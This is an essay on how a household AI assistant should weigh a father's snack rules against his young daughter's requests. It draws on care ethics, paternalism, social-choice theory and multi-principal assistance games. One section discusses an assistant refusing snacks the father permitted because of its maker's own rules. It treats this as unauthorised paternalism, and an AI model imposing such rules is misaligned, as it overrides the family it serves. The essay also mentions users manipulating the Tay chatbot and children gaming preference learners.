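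Suppose a father has hidden a packet of biscuits behind the rice. An assistant that doesn't mention them to his daughter is hardly deceiving her, but if she asks whether there are any and it says no, it is lying. Feeding research gives some support to limits that children don't notice. The father could set such a limit without any lie if he stopped buying biscuits, whereas hiding them creates a temptation to lie.

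A lie about the packet would hide the rule from the girl, so she couldn't object to it, though at nine she can judge whether a rule is fair. Parents often deceive children kindly, about Father Christmas or the birthday cake in the garage, but they bring out the cake at the party, and the father never means her to find the packet. The lie might still avoid a quarrel, and perhaps the extra longing that a visible ban seems to produce. It might also seem less disrespectful than lying to an adult, because her judgement is still immature.

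If a child discovers that her father fibbed to her about biscuits, she knows him well enough to understand why, and he will be there to make it up to her. She has no comparable way to judge a home assistant. Once it has lied to her about biscuits, she has a reason to doubt it when it warns her that something contains nuts. The assistant can avoid this by telling her to ask her father.

Hospitals already treat honesty with a child as a separate question from parents' authority over treatment. The Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne cites disagreements between staff and parents about telling a child the truth as an example of what leads to ethics referrals. Staff would not need to refer these disagreements if parents' authority over treatment also settled what to tell the child.

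Telling a parent what a child has eaten is sometimes part of good care. Brighouse and Swift describe one parent taking over a toddler from another, who needs to know when she last ate, whether she ate well and what mood she is in. A babysitter who mentions that the girl had two biscuits is passing on the same kind of information. The father holds his daughter's interests in trust, and he can't look after them well if he knows nothing about what she eats.

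An assistant can also keep every request a girl makes, word for word, for years. Her father has much less need of that record. If she wonders whether biscuits make people fat, she may want to ask someone other than him, and she can't if he reads every question. Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children against arbitrary interference with their privacy. The article binds states, but a child has the same interest in privacy at home, and that interest grows as she gets older. Under a reasonable arrangement, the assistant would tell the father what he needs to know to feed her properly, and would tell her what it passes on.

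If a child describes serious harm, for example if she says that she makes herself sick after meals, a parent should hear about it even if nobody asked for reports. But if she says that her father keeps food from her, telling him could put her in more danger, and she needs help from another adult.

### Rules that no parent set

Suppose instead that the father has set no limit, and the assistant refuses the biscuits because its maker thinks children should eat less sugar. The maker is not the girl's parent, and her father has given it no authority to set such a rule. Schroeder notes that companies can be paternalistic, as individuals and states can. Here the company would be acting paternalistically towards the girl, and perhaps overriding a decision her father had thought about carefully.

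*Making Medical Decisions for Children* (Baines, 2015) argues that neither parents nor clinicians have an infallible grasp of a child's interests, and that all of them should justify their choices. A company that has never met the child is in a weaker position than either to claim that it has better information. It also cannot simply follow official advice, because the authorities disagree.

Even the philosopher Bach, who argues in *Children and Added Sugar* for regulating sugar much like tobacco, leaves this decision with the father. He would forbid shops to sell very sugary products to minors, with a sugar limit low enough to cover Dr Pepper and Froot Loops. He argues that childhood obesity can narrow a person's later choices, and that companies design and advertise products to exploit children's taste for sweetness. Parents could still give their children these products. Bach compares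 this to allowing a child a small glass of wine at Sunday dinner, which he thinks does less harm than a ban would. He thinks social workers should intervene only when the sugar harms a child more than restricting the parents would.

Bach's proposal suggests treating two similar requests differently. If the girl asks the assistant to order biscuits, as the six-year-old in Dallas did, the assistant is helping a shop sell to a child, so its maker has good reason to require an adult's approval, even if no parent thought to set that up. If she asks for a packet her father bought and put in an open cupboard, nobody is selling her anything, and his silence looks more like permission.

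The maker may still refuse to take part in some of a parent's decisions. Gillam told the Pediatric Ethics Podcast about parents who wanted a surgeon to amputate a child's leg that he might have been able to save. Their decision seemed to fall inside the zone of parental discretion, but she treats whether the surgeon should perform an operation he thought wrong as a separate ethical question. A maker can similarly refuse to build an assistant that lies to children, because a father who wants to lie can do it himself. But if the assistant controls the lock and refuses biscuits he has allowed, the maker is deciding what his daughter eats.

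Fixed limits make sense where the danger is serious and nearly every parent would want them, such as a ban on serving spirits to a nine-year-old. Diekema's condition that most parents would find the intervention reasonable is a good test for a rule that applies in a million homes. The maker also has to decide what the assistant does when parents have said nothing. The assistant could ask a parent before giving a young child a second sweet, as long as parents can see this setting and change it.

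If the father seems too permissive, the assistant can raise it with him. Feiring, Traina and colleagues, in *Avoiding hypersensitive reluctance to address parental responsibility in childhood obesity*, argue that doctors shouldn't avoid the subject as a general rule, though what responsibility requires of parents depends on their capacities. *New Ethical Guidance on Pediatric Decision Making* describes recommendations under which clinicians may try to change a parent's mind but should respect the decision unless it puts the child at serious risk of imminent harm. An assistant might mention to the father that the household is going through four packets a week. If he says he knows, it should drop the subject and not try to persuade his daughter instead.

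A maker might answer that nobody has to buy its assistant. Parents who choose a kitchen system because it is strict have authorised its rules, much as they accept a nursery's ban on sweets when they enrol a child. That is a good answer if the father knew the rules when he bought the system and can switch them off or do without it. It doesn't cover a sugar limit that arrives in a software update, as the advertisements did on Samsung's refrigerators, so the maker would have to ask him before adding one.

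## What does care ethics ask of the assistant?

A father could use his authority over food correctly every evening and still have a daughter who feels nobody listens to her. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, is concerned with failures of this kind. Feminist philosophers have developed it, mostly since the 1980s, by thinking about what it takes to look after people who can't look after themselves.

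In *The Ethics of Care*, Held (2006) objects that most moral theories picture society as a collection of independent adults who cooperate when it suits them. But everyone starts life as a child, dependent on people they didn't choose and who have far more power than they do. Held thinks morality should start from the claims of the particular people in our care, so a father doesn't need a universal rule to permit him to worry about his own daughter's dinner before other children's.

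The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* explains that care ethicists want to promote the wellbeing of carers as well as of the people they care for. Held adds that people in a caring relationship act for themselves and the other person together, which is neither selfish nor altruistic. She would therefore be wary of asking whether the assistant should serve the father or his daughter, as though one of them had to lose. Both benefit if they stay on good terms at five o'clock, but they still have to settle whether the biscuits come out of the cupboard.

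### What a request for biscuits may express

The philosopher of education Noddings (2005), in *Identifying and responding to needs in education*, distinguishes expressed needs from inferred ones. An expressed need comes from the person who has it, through her words or behaviour, while an inferred need is one that someone else attributes to her. The girl expresses a need for biscuits, and her father infers that she needs an appetite for dinner.

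Expressed needs also require interpretation, because people hide what they need, sometimes even from themselves. Noddings quotes an 11-year-old who misbehaved at school so that teachers who saw her bruises would think she deserved them. A child who asks for biscuits is rarely hiding anything so serious, but the request can still mean several things.

The girl may be hungry, in which case bread and cheese will help, and a rule about sweets allows them. If she is bored, food will occupy her for only a few minutes. If she is talking to the assistant because she wants company and nobody else is there, food won't help, and it would be better to tell her that her father finishes work at half past. She may also be testing whether the rule holds when he is out of the room. In that case, a calm, consistent answer will probably help her more than a long negotiation.

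The child may also just like biscuits, in which case she would find it tiresome to be asked whether she was lonely. The assistant could ask whether she is hungry or just wants something sweet, and believe her unless it has a good reason not to.

The word "need" can also mislead the child. "You need an apple" sounds like a fact about her, when it may only be an adult's plan for her. It is more honest for the assistant to say "Your dad wants you to be hungry for dinner," and she then knows to take any objection to him.

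Noddings doesn't think that carers must satisfy every want. She offers four tests for treating a want as a need:

1. The want is fairly stable over time, or it is intense.
2. It serves a good or at least harmless end, which would be hard to reach without the thing wanted.
3. The people asked have the means to grant it.
4. The person who wants it is willing and able to contribute.

The five o'clock biscuits usually fail the second test, because bread would satisfy the girl's hunger and she will have something sweet in two hours. They are more likely to pass if a friend is visiting and she wants something to share. To meet the fourth test, she could offer to give up her sweet after dinner or help bake the next batch. Noddings warns against turning this contribution into a bribe, where a parent grants the want in return for unrelated good behaviour. A biscuit for tidying her bedroom would be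 a bribe, and an assistant that awarded points for chores could easily start offering such bribes.

The first test works badly for habits. The more regularly the girl eats biscuits at five, the more stable and intense her want is likely to become, which is what worries her father. If the want passes the test, he knows that it matters to her, but he still has to decide whether it is good for her.

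### When the father stands by his rule

Noddings considers a parent authoritarian if they insist on every inferred need and permissive if they give way at every challenge. When a child objects, she thinks the adult should look for the need beneath the objection and check whether the inferred need still serves its purpose. If the father only wants to protect the child's appetite for dinner, and a late train has delayed dinner until nine, refusing a snack at five no longer serves that purpose.

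Noddings takes her example of a parent who changes his mind from Sinclair Lewis's novel *Babbitt*. The father has always assumed his son needs a college degree. When the son finally admits he wants to be a mechanic, the father listens and gives his blessing. But Noddings also writes that teachers and parents "do sometimes know what is best". After thinking it through, they may stand by the need they inferred, even if the child is bored or angry.

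Philosophers' conditions for paternalism help to decide whether the father may refuse, but Noddings is at least as interested in what he does afterwards. She thinks a carer who judges a need to be harmful should still respond in a way that keeps the relationship going, and must consider how to help the person the decision hurts. The father should therefore listen to his daughter and talk it over with her, open to changing his mind. She should also have to reconsider why she wants biscuits every afternoon.

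An assistant can do part of this. Noddings says pupils who ask why they have to study something deserve an answer, because they are looking for meaning in what adults make them do. The girl who asks "Why not?" deserves one for the same reason. Noddings allows a teacher to reply, in effect, that the authorities require both teacher and pupils to do a dull lesson, but a teacher who says this often should start questioning the curriculum. "Because your father said so" is honest in the same way, but if it is the only reason the assistant can ever give, the father should supply a better one or reconsider the rule, since the assistant can't reconsider it for him.

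Some critics think care ethics pays too much attention to a child's present distress and too little to adult restraint. Noddings allows refusal, so the criticism isn't quite fair to her, but she says little about how firm a parent should be when conversation fails. She admits that a full treatment would take at least one volume. A parent who has already explained the reasons several times may reasonably want a quicker method.

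### Tronto's four phases at the cupboard

The political scientist Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries*, describes four phases of care that she worked out with Berenice Fisher, and matches each to its own virtue. Someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for it, someone does the work, and the person cared for responds.

Attentiveness belongs to the first phase of care. Tronto regards failing to notice other people's needs as a moral fault, and says that noticing them requires us to set our own plans aside for a while. An assistant has an advantage here over a father who has had a bad day at work. But its maker also has plans, which may include selling sponsored snacks. Attentiveness also differs from monitoring, since a person can log every time the cupboard is opened without noticing that the girl sounds miserable.

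Responsibility means accepting the need as one's own to deal with. Tronto contrasts it with obligation, which comes from promises and formal agreements. The maker might owe the girl nothing under a contract, but we can be responsible for a need because we helped to create it or because nobody else will meet it. If a locked cupboard keeps her hungry, the people who designed and installed the lock share that responsibility. For the assistant, this means offering what the rule allows and reaching an adult if that isn't enough.

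Good intentions don't guarantee competence. Tronto imagines a school that orders a teacher who knows no mathematics to teach it. He does his best, and the officials can claim to have taken care of the problem, but the pupils still don't learn mathematics. A father who leaves snack time to an assistant that doesn't know about his daughter's nut allergy is in much the same position as those officials. So is a company that advertises the assistant as able to manage children's meals. Competence here includes knowing what food is in the house, what she can safely eat, and how to refuse a nine-year-old without lecturing.

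The last virtue, responsiveness, depends on the person receiving care. Tronto describes a volunteer who brings a hot meal to someone with limited mobility. Feeding her would be quicker for the volunteer, but she may prefer to feed herself. Her response shows whether the help met her need or only saved the volunteer time. The girl may likewise want to cut up her own apple, even if a kitchen robot does it faster and more evenly. If she is still hungry after a snack, the assistant guessed wrong and should try again.

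Tronto also warns that imagining ourselves in another person's place isn't enough, because we may assume that they are just like us. We should instead consider their position as they express it. For example, a father who never liked sweets may think that waiting until seven is easy for his child.

Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, doubts that satisfying consumers is the same as caring for people adequately, partly because people who need care often can't choose and judge as a well-informed shopper would. Customer ratings, which a maker might prefer to use, may therefore be a poor measure of the assistant's care. The father's rating would show how he liked the result, and his daughter would probably give five stars to an assistant that handed over the packet, but neither rating would show whether she had been hungry.

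Good care also requires the four phases to fit together, and in hospitals they often don't. In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto describes a nurse who sees something the doctor has missed but has no authority to correct him. The same thing can happen in a kitchen, where the father makes the rule, a company designs the responses and the assistant hears the complaint. If the assistant learns that the girl is hungry every day at five but can't tell her father, the rule will stay wrong until he has time to notice the problem himself.

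### The father's own claim to care

When the father's rule serves his own wish for quiet, the philosopher Kittay (1997), in *Women, Welfare, and a Public Ethic of Care*, gives a reason to take that wish seriously. Someone who looks after a dependent person has less time and freedom to provide for herself, so she comes to depend on others. Kittay was defending public support for poor American mothers, and argued that their dependence came from their care work, not from a flaw in their character.

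Eva Kittay's principle of "doulia" is named after the doula, who looks after a new mother while the mother looks after her baby. It holds that because we all needed care to survive, we should make it possible for others, including carers, to get the care they need. A child doesn't have to repay her own carer. Other people do that, and she may one day care for someone else.

On this view, the father's tiredness is a good reason for somebody to help him, but a weaker reason for his daughter to go without something harmless, since she isn't the one who owes him help. Another adult could cook, his employer could let him leave earlier, or the assistant could order the groceries. The girl can still make small concessions, such as waiting for an answer until he is off the phone. Kittay had in mind carers who risk poverty and abuse. A noisy half hour before dinner is a much smaller burden, though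 a parent on his own faces it every day.

Kittay also describes a historical episode that the makers of home assistants might take as a warning. Early in the twentieth century, well-educated American reformers won pensions for poor mothers, then inspected their housekeeping and interfered with how immigrant families fed their children. Drawing on the historian Gwendolyn Mink, Kittay says the reformers treated the mother as a conduit to the child. An assistant that continually corrected the father for the sake of his daughter's diet would treat him the same way.

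Once his needs count as well as hers, they can conflict. Suppose he has a migraine and needs quiet, his daughter wants company, and her brother needs help with his homework. Critics object that care ethics tells us to attend to all of them but doesn't say who comes first. Tronto largely agrees. She writes in *Moral Boundaries* that there will always be more needs than anyone can meet, and that we need a theory of justice to tell the more urgent from the less urgent. She thinks the most promising guide is Martha Nussbaum's work on the capabilities that people need help to develop. Held prefers to keep care and justice distinct. She gives care priority in families but wants the basic requirements of justice met too. She says that a parent who persistently favours one child without a reason such as greater need isn't caring well for both.

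This yields a rough order in which hunger comes before boredom and a migraine before a craving. It doesn't settle conflicts between needs of similar urgency. For those, Tronto falls back on Aristotle's idea that the right course depends on the context, which gives an assistant little help with an immediate decision. Care ethicists are more useful earlier, when people are still finding out what each of them needs. The father wants quiet and his daughter wants company, so she might draw at the table while he rests on the sofa. Where no such arrangement exists, somebody still has to weigh his need against hers.

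### Care and power inside a family

A more serious objection is that care can hide domination. If maintaining relationships matters so much, a girl with a controlling father might conclude that she should keep the peace, and a mother who does all the cooking might be told that this is her special virtue. A parent can also present almost any demand as an inferred need, as when a father who dislikes his daughter's figure says that she needs to eat less.

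Held warns that benevolent concern can turn into controlling domination, and that treating the home as private has left women and children exposed to violence. She responds that care is a standard as well as an activity, so we can use it to criticise how families behave. She also discusses the philosopher Diemut Bubeck, who argues that an adequate ethic of care must address who does the caring work, since women do most of it unpaid.

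A home assistant could make an unequal arrangement worse. In one household, the mother might feed the children while the father pays for the assistant, sets its rules and reads its record of every snack she allows. If the assistant tried to keep the family harmonious by obeying him, it would give him more power over her. Kittay points out that a carer who depends on a partner's income already has a weaker bargaining position, because she would lose more by leaving.

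Kittay argues that a carer is accountable first to the dependent person, even if somebody else pays, because that person benefits from the work. A carpenter, by contrast, answers to the customer, who both pays for the table and benefits from it. Kittay uses this argument to show that the state shouldn't supervise mothers merely because it supports them, so applying it to a machine is an extension. If it carries over, the daughter is as entitled as her father to complain that the assistant serves her badly, even though he pays for the subscription.

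In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto observes that families usually leave their lines of power unspoken, while institutions have to discuss theirs openly. Setting up an assistant pushes a family some way towards open discussion, since somebody must enter whose rule applies and who may change it. That could start a useful argument between two parents, but one of them could also enter the settings without discussing them.

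Held and Tronto can answer the charge that care ethics excuses domination, but they do so partly by appealing to justice. A designer who took from care ethics only the advice to preserve relationships would leave out the part that protects the weaker person. In serious cases, such as when a parent underfeeds a child, the harm threshold gives clearer guidance, and nobody should delay help to keep the family on good terms.

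### Whether an assistant can care

Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, uses "care" for a kind of labour, an attitude and a virtue. An assistant can do some of the labour, such as heating soup or remembering an allergy. The attitude is an emotional bond with another person and an investment in how her life goes. Kittay argues that labour without this attitude won't be good care, because the carer won't be open enough to understand what the other person needs.

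She was writing about people, and her reason leaves room for disagreement about whether a machine needs the attitude too. If the attitude matters only because it helps a carer to understand, then an assistant that reliably worked out what the girl needed could give good care without feeling anything. Engineers could test how often it got this right. But when a child says she is hungry, she may also want someone to care that she is. A machine that said all the right things wouldn't give her that unless it did care, and there is no good evidence that any kitchen assistant does.

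People can also do caring work without a caring disposition. Tronto mentions that someone who checks vital signs in a nursing home may think of it only as a job, and she reserves "care" for cases that combine the activity with the disposition. The patient still benefits from the check. Similarly, an assistant can be useful at the cupboard without caring about anyone, provided that the girl also has people who care about her.

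The child might still feel that the assistant cares about her. For Noddings, a caring relationship exists only if the person receiving care recognises it, so a parent's efforts can fail if the child doesn't recognise them as care. With an assistant, the child could instead respond warmly to care that nobody is giving. An assistant that told her it had missed her all day would encourage this mistake, but it can be friendly without making such claims.

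Care ethics also gives the father a reason not to leave every refusal to the assistant. Kittay writes that affection can turn unpleasant tasks into times of trust that reward both people, and dealing with a hungry, argumentative child could be such a task. Tronto calls attentiveness an achievement, and the father is unlikely to get better at it without practice.

But a parent can also have too much practice at caring. Tronto describes the rage of carers whose own needs go unmet and says they are likely to vent it on the people they look after. A father who has cooked, cleaned and argued since six in the morning may snap at his daughter over a biscuit, so help with the chores would protect her as well as him. Kittay sees a problem in treating human carers as mere instruments of someone else's independence. Giving chores to a machine avoids this problem because a machine has no independence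 of its own to lose.

Kittay contrasts the doula, who supports the mother while she cares for her infant, with the paid baby nurse, who takes over the infant's care and displaces the mother. An assistant works like the doula when it starts the pasta and orders tomorrow's milk so that the father can sit with his daughter for ten minutes, but like the baby nurse when it handles all her requests so that he never has to come downstairs.

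When he can't come downstairs because he has a shift to finish or a baby to settle, the assistant can offer the girl some toast, tell her when he will be free, and let him know that she would like to see him.

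## Can the parent's and the child's interests be weighed against each other?

When a father needs quiet and his daughter wants company, care ethicists look for an arrangement that suits them both, but sometimes there isn't one. Economists and computer scientists often handle such conflicts by giving each person's stake a number and calculating. The method is easiest to judge on a small case with invented numbers, where every step is visible, including the choices somebody has to make before calculating.

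### A formula for several users

Yang and colleagues write the assistant's task as one formula:

maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(Cˢʰᵃʳᵉ, Π)

The assistant chooses the permitted action with the highest weighted total of the users' scores. The symbols have the following meanings.

- *a* is a possible action, such as unlocking the cupboard.
- *i* stands for each user in turn, here the father and his daughter.
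- *Uᵢ* is that user's utility score for the action.
- *Cᵢ* is the user's private context, such as the girl having skipped lunch, and *pᵢ* is the user's level of authority.
- *wᵢ* is the weight on the user's score. It can't be negative, and somebody outside the calculation has to specify it.
- *F* is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the information everyone shares (*Cˢʰᵃʳᵉ*) and on a policy (*Π*).

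The policy can forbid an action however high its total. For example, it stops the assistant from granting a request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority, and from giving private information to people who have no right to it.

Yang and colleagues set the weights, scores and limits themselves for their tests of current models. They leave to future work the general problem of combining people's preferences, with weights that may differ from task to task.

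### Choosing a snack by arithmetic

Suppose the assistant has three options at five o'clock, and that it somehow knows how much the father and daughter each like them.

| Option | Daughter | Father | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits now | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing until dinner | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Fruit now and a biscuit after dinner | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 |

Economists often start with the Pareto principle. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) gives two versions of it. In the weaker one, an option is better if everybody prefers it. Neither version helps here, because any switch between the options makes either the parent or the child worse off. The assistant therefore needs a way to weigh one person's loss against the other's gain.

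Fruit scores highest, with a total of 13, when the father's and daughter's interests count equally. Waiting for dinner would score highest only if his interests counted more than six times as much as hers, and biscuits only if his counted less than four-sevenths as much.

Under strict parental priority, the assistant ranks the options by the father's score and uses his daughter's only to break ties. She gets nothing until dinner, although the fruit would have lowered his score by one point and raised hers by six. That seems a poor result even to someone who thinks the decision is his.

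But a designer can give priority to the father's rule instead of his score. The rule allows one sweet a day, after dinner, so the girl could have fruit now and a biscuit later. If the assistant first excludes the five o'clock biscuits under that rule, and then adds up the scores for the remaining options, the girl gets her fruit. Her father still has the final say over sweets, but he no longer gets his way on every small preference he never made into a rule.

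The mathematician John Nash proposed another method for bargaining. It multiplies the two people's gains, measuring each gain from what that person would get if the two failed to agree. If that fallback is zero for both, the product is 42 for fruit and zero for the other options. Multiplying favours options that give something to both people, because the product is zero if either person gains nothing.

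The zero fallback needs defending, because none of the options leaves both people with nothing. That would take something like a quarrel that ended with no biscuit and a ruined dinner. In most homes, if the father and daughter can't agree, his rule stands and she waits, which gives her 0 and him 8. With that as the fallback, the fruit leaves him a point worse off, so he has no reason to accept it and she waits. Nash's method is a reasonable account of what two bargainers would settle for, but a less convincing account of fairness to a child, who has so little to bargain with.

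### Why exaggeration pays

The assistant doesn't know anyone's score, so it may have to ask. If the girl says that biscuits now are worth 30 to her, the totals become 30, 8 and 13, and she gets the biscuits, as she would with any number above 13. She gains by lying, because the biscuits are really worth 10 to her and the fruit she would otherwise get is worth only 6.

A limit of ten points per option doesn't solve the problem. The daughter can report the biscuits truthfully at 10 and claim that fruit is worth only 2. The totals are then 10 for biscuits, 8 for waiting and 9 for fruit, so she gets the biscuits again. Her father can also misreport his scores, giving 10 to waiting and 0 to fruit. If she gives fruit a zero too, biscuits and waiting tie at 10 and fruit gets 0. If the assistant tosses a coin to break the tie, she gets 5 on average and he gets 4, by their true scores. Honest reports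 would have given them 6 and 7.

Nash's product prevents some of this kind of exaggeration. If the girl triples all her scores, the product for fruit rises to 126 and the products for the other options stay at zero, so fruit is still chosen, whereas the plain sum would give her the biscuits. She could still distort the product by misreporting how much she likes one option compared with another.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no clever choice of rule removes the problem. His theorem covers any rule that turns people's reports into a decision, as long as they may have any preferences at all. At least one of three things must be true:

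1. One person always decides.
2. Only two outcomes are possible.
3. Somebody's best report sometimes depends on what the others report, so simply being honest is not always the best policy.

Strict parental priority avoids manipulation because the father decides. Unless he is indifferent, his daughter's answer changes nothing, so she has no reason to exaggerate. For the same reason, an assistant that follows this rule could fail to help her when she truthfully says she is hungry.

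Limiting the choice to two options also removes the incentive to vote dishonestly. If the options are fruit and nothing, and the assistant counts one vote from each person and breaks ties with a coin toss, neither gains by voting for the option they like less. But whoever left biscuits off the list has already decided most of what the parent and child disagree about.

Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. A family could toss a coin every afternoon to decide who chooses the snack. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the girl would get biscuits half the time and nothing the other half. She and her parent would both be worse off on average than if she had fruit every day.

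The theorem is weaker when people's preferences have a simple shape. Suppose a father and daughter only have to settle how many biscuits she can have. She wants three, he wants none, and each likes a number less the further it is from their favourite. The assistant could take the middle one of three numbers: hers, his and a standing default of one. She would get one biscuit, even if she asked for a hundred. The rule is attractive for a kitchen, although somebody has to choose the default. It also fails if her preferences don't have that shape. When a friend is visiting, she might prefer either two biscuits or none to just one, because the children would fight over a single biscuit.

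Economists also prevent exaggeration by charging people for the effect their claims have on others. In a family, this would mean making the girl pay from her pocket money for a dinner she was too full to eat. Since the money comes from her father, her willingness to pay would mostly reflect how much he gives her.

A nine-year-old who says she is starving isn't scheming or working out any totals, but if saying so reliably gets her biscuits, she will probably say it more often.

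### What people's own choices reveal

An assistant could try to learn what people want by watching them instead of asking. The simplest version, with one person, is called an assistance game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns acting to achieve the human's objective, which only the human knows at first. The robot revises its estimate of the objective after each human action. The human has no motive to mislead the robot because they share the same objective.

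*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people. The robot tries to maximise some combination of their payoffs, such as the sum or the payoff of whoever does worst. Each person still cares about their own payoff, so someone may gain by misleading the robot. Gibbard's theorem applies if people care much less about what happens while the robot is watching than about what it does afterwards.

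Suppose the assistant watches how many sweets the father and daughter each set out for the day and serves the average. He sets out one. She wants three, so she sets out five to bring the average to three. In a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading behaviour of this kind for a common family of learning methods. They also mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Pranksters sent it extreme messages, and it was making racist remarks in less than a day.

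The girl loses nothing by setting out five sweets if she doesn't have to eat them, but she might reconsider if she does. The main idea of the second paper is that people have a reason to behave honestly while the robot watches if they have to live with the consequences of what they do. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions.

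They suppose that each person tries to maximise

β × (payoff from their own action) + (expected payoff from what the robot then does).

The number β measures how much the person's own action matters to them compared with the robot's. By lying, the person loses at least β times the gap between their favourite option and the next best, and gains at most M from the robot's action. If γ is the smallest such gap for anyone involved, honesty is everybody's best policy whenever β is greater than M/γ. In the snack example, M is 10 and the smallest gap is the father's, between 8 and 7, so each person's own action would have to matter to them more than ten times as much as the assistant's.

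That is a demanding condition, but a smaller β also helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider a vote in which three people choose among three options and the most popular one wins. When a vote affects only the final result, a third of the possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically. When voters also receive the option they vote for, and it matters as much to them as the final result, the share falls to a ninth.

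The father meets the condition fairly well. He shops, cooks and eats, so his choices take money and effort, and the assistant can learn a good deal about his tastes from them. His daughter doesn't buy the food and may not be able to reach it. Asking for biscuits requires no money or effort from her, and her whole payoff depends on the assistant's reply. For her β is close to zero, where the theorem causes the most trouble. An assistant that learned from everyone's behaviour would therefore tend to have good evidence about the adult and poor evidence about the child.

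A parent can change this by letting the child decide how to use a limited allowance, such as the seven sweets a week. Taking one on Monday leaves fewer for Friday, so the assistant can learn more from her choice than from her pleading. School lunches and pocket money could provide similar evidence. The method still depends on her father honouring the allowance and on her thinking as far ahead as Friday. If she is impulsive, her choice shows only what she wanted at that moment, and she may regret it by the weekend.

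Even when people behave honestly, their choices may not show the assistant which option is best for them overall. Left to themselves, the daughter would take biscuits and the father would have her wait. Neither would choose fruit with a biscuit later, though it has the highest total for the two of them. Fickinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which two people score three options (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest sum but is neither person's favourite. A robot helping one person can watch for the favourite and then stick with it, but with several people the same strategy can produce losses that keep growing with every later decision.

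The researchers' remedy is to let people collect a reward only for choices they haven't made before. In a kitchen, the girl might have to choose each snack once before she could repeat any. She would presumably take biscuits on Monday and her next favourite on Tuesday, so by the end of the week the assistant would know her whole ranking, but not whether fruit was a close second or a distant one. The researchers prove a limit on how badly their method can do, but the limit gets weaker as the number of options grows, and they didn't test it on families.

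### Counting the child's good twice

Better information wouldn't remove the most serious difficulty with the example. The father gives waiting a score of 8, but most of that is his opinion about what is good for his daughter, and hardly any of it concerns his own life. Suppose the assistant could separate the two parts.

| Option | What she wants | His view of her good | His own interests |
|---|---|---|---|
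| Biscuits now | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing until dinner | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Fruit now and a biscuit after dinner | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Of the 13 points for fruit, 11 are about the daughter. If she already considered her teeth and appetite when deciding what she wants, adding her father's view counts them twice. If she didn't, the total combines what she wants with a judgement about her wellbeing, as if both were amounts of the same thing.

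Even if fruit is a sensible answer here, the method goes wrong when other relatives share the father's opinion. Suppose the girl's mother, grandmother and aunt all agree with him about what is good for her and have nothing at stake themselves. Each of them adds 7 points to waiting and 5 to fruit. Waiting now totals 29 and fruit 28, so she gets nothing until dinner, although her teeth, appetite and hunger are the same as before.

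The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a problem of this kind for utilitarians, who want to maximise the total satisfaction of preferences. As Chang explains, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. His example was a law school that excluded black applicants. A white applicant might support the policy because it improved his own chances, or because he despised black people. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because a person's chances would then depend on how much others liked her as well as on the competing demands for scarce places.

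A father's love for his daughter is nothing like racial contempt, but Dworkin counted preferences based on either as external. If the girl and her brother both want the last biscuit and their father favours the boy, counting the father's preference would tip the total, and the girl would lose because her father loves her less. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* accepts excluding such preferences because they let partiality into a method meant to treat everyone equally. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) treats valuing one person's preference twice as a moral inconsistency, whatever its effect on the total.

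H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting. A father might well agree, since he cares more about his daughter's health than about the price of biscuits, and a calculation that includes only the price seems to misrepresent what he cares about. Dworkin answered critics partly by arguing that a utilitarian can't stay neutral about a Nazi's wish that some people should count for less, because the wish contradicts the principle that everyone's preferences count equally. This argument works against the Nazi but not against the father, because he doesn't think his daughter counts for less.

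A better reason to keep the father's opinion out of the sum is that it is a claim about the girl's wellbeing, which can be right or wrong. If two thermometers in a room show 20 and 22 degrees, we ask which is more reliable rather than adding the readings, because both are evidence about one temperature. In the same way, what the father knows about her teeth and what the girl knows about her hunger are both evidence about how a snack would affect her. Agreement from her aunt might make everyone more confident about that effect without making it any larger.

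But leaving out the father's opinion makes things worse. With only her wants and his own interests counted, biscuits total 10, waiting 1 and fruit 8, so she gets the biscuits. The child's immediate preference has become the only measure of her good. The economist John Harsanyi would correct her preference first, and add up only the "true" preferences people would have if they were informed, careful and calm. These are idealised desires again, and they raise the same difficulties for young children.

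The more direct correction is to replace her wants with an estimate of her wellbeing that includes enjoyment, health and having some say. Suppose the estimate is 4 for biscuits, 5 for waiting and 8 for fruit. With the father's interests added, the totals are 4, 6 and 10. Fruit scores highest, and each person's good is now counted only once. But somebody has to make the estimate, and the father and daughter may disagree about it as much as they did about the biscuits. Once somebody has supplied the numbers and weights, these totals can be used to compare his quiet with her good, but they don't determine whose judgement of her good to use.

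Separating the father's interests from his opinions is also hard in practice. According to *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, critics doubt whether a clear line divides personal from external preferences. If the father wants his daughter to come to the table hungry, he wants it partly for himself and partly for her. A vegetarian father who doesn't want bacon fried in his kitchen objects on moral grounds, but he would also have to smell it. Dworkin would exclude personal preferences that depend on external ones, while Chang would count them as far as they concern the person's own life. On Chang's view, avoiding the smell is among the father's own interests, but his wish that his daughter never eat bacon at a friend's house is not.

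A single score can hide bad motives as well as confusion. In an example that Chang describes, the economist Amartya Sen compares two societies with identical levels of utility. In one, a poor person gains from a tax on a rich person. In the other, the same poor person gains because the government lets him torture the rich person for fun. A method that uses only utility levels would rate the two societies equally. Likewise, a father's score of 8 might come from worry about his daughter's teeth or from enjoying being obeyed, and an assistant that stored only the score would treat both cases alike.

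### Comparing her ten with his eight

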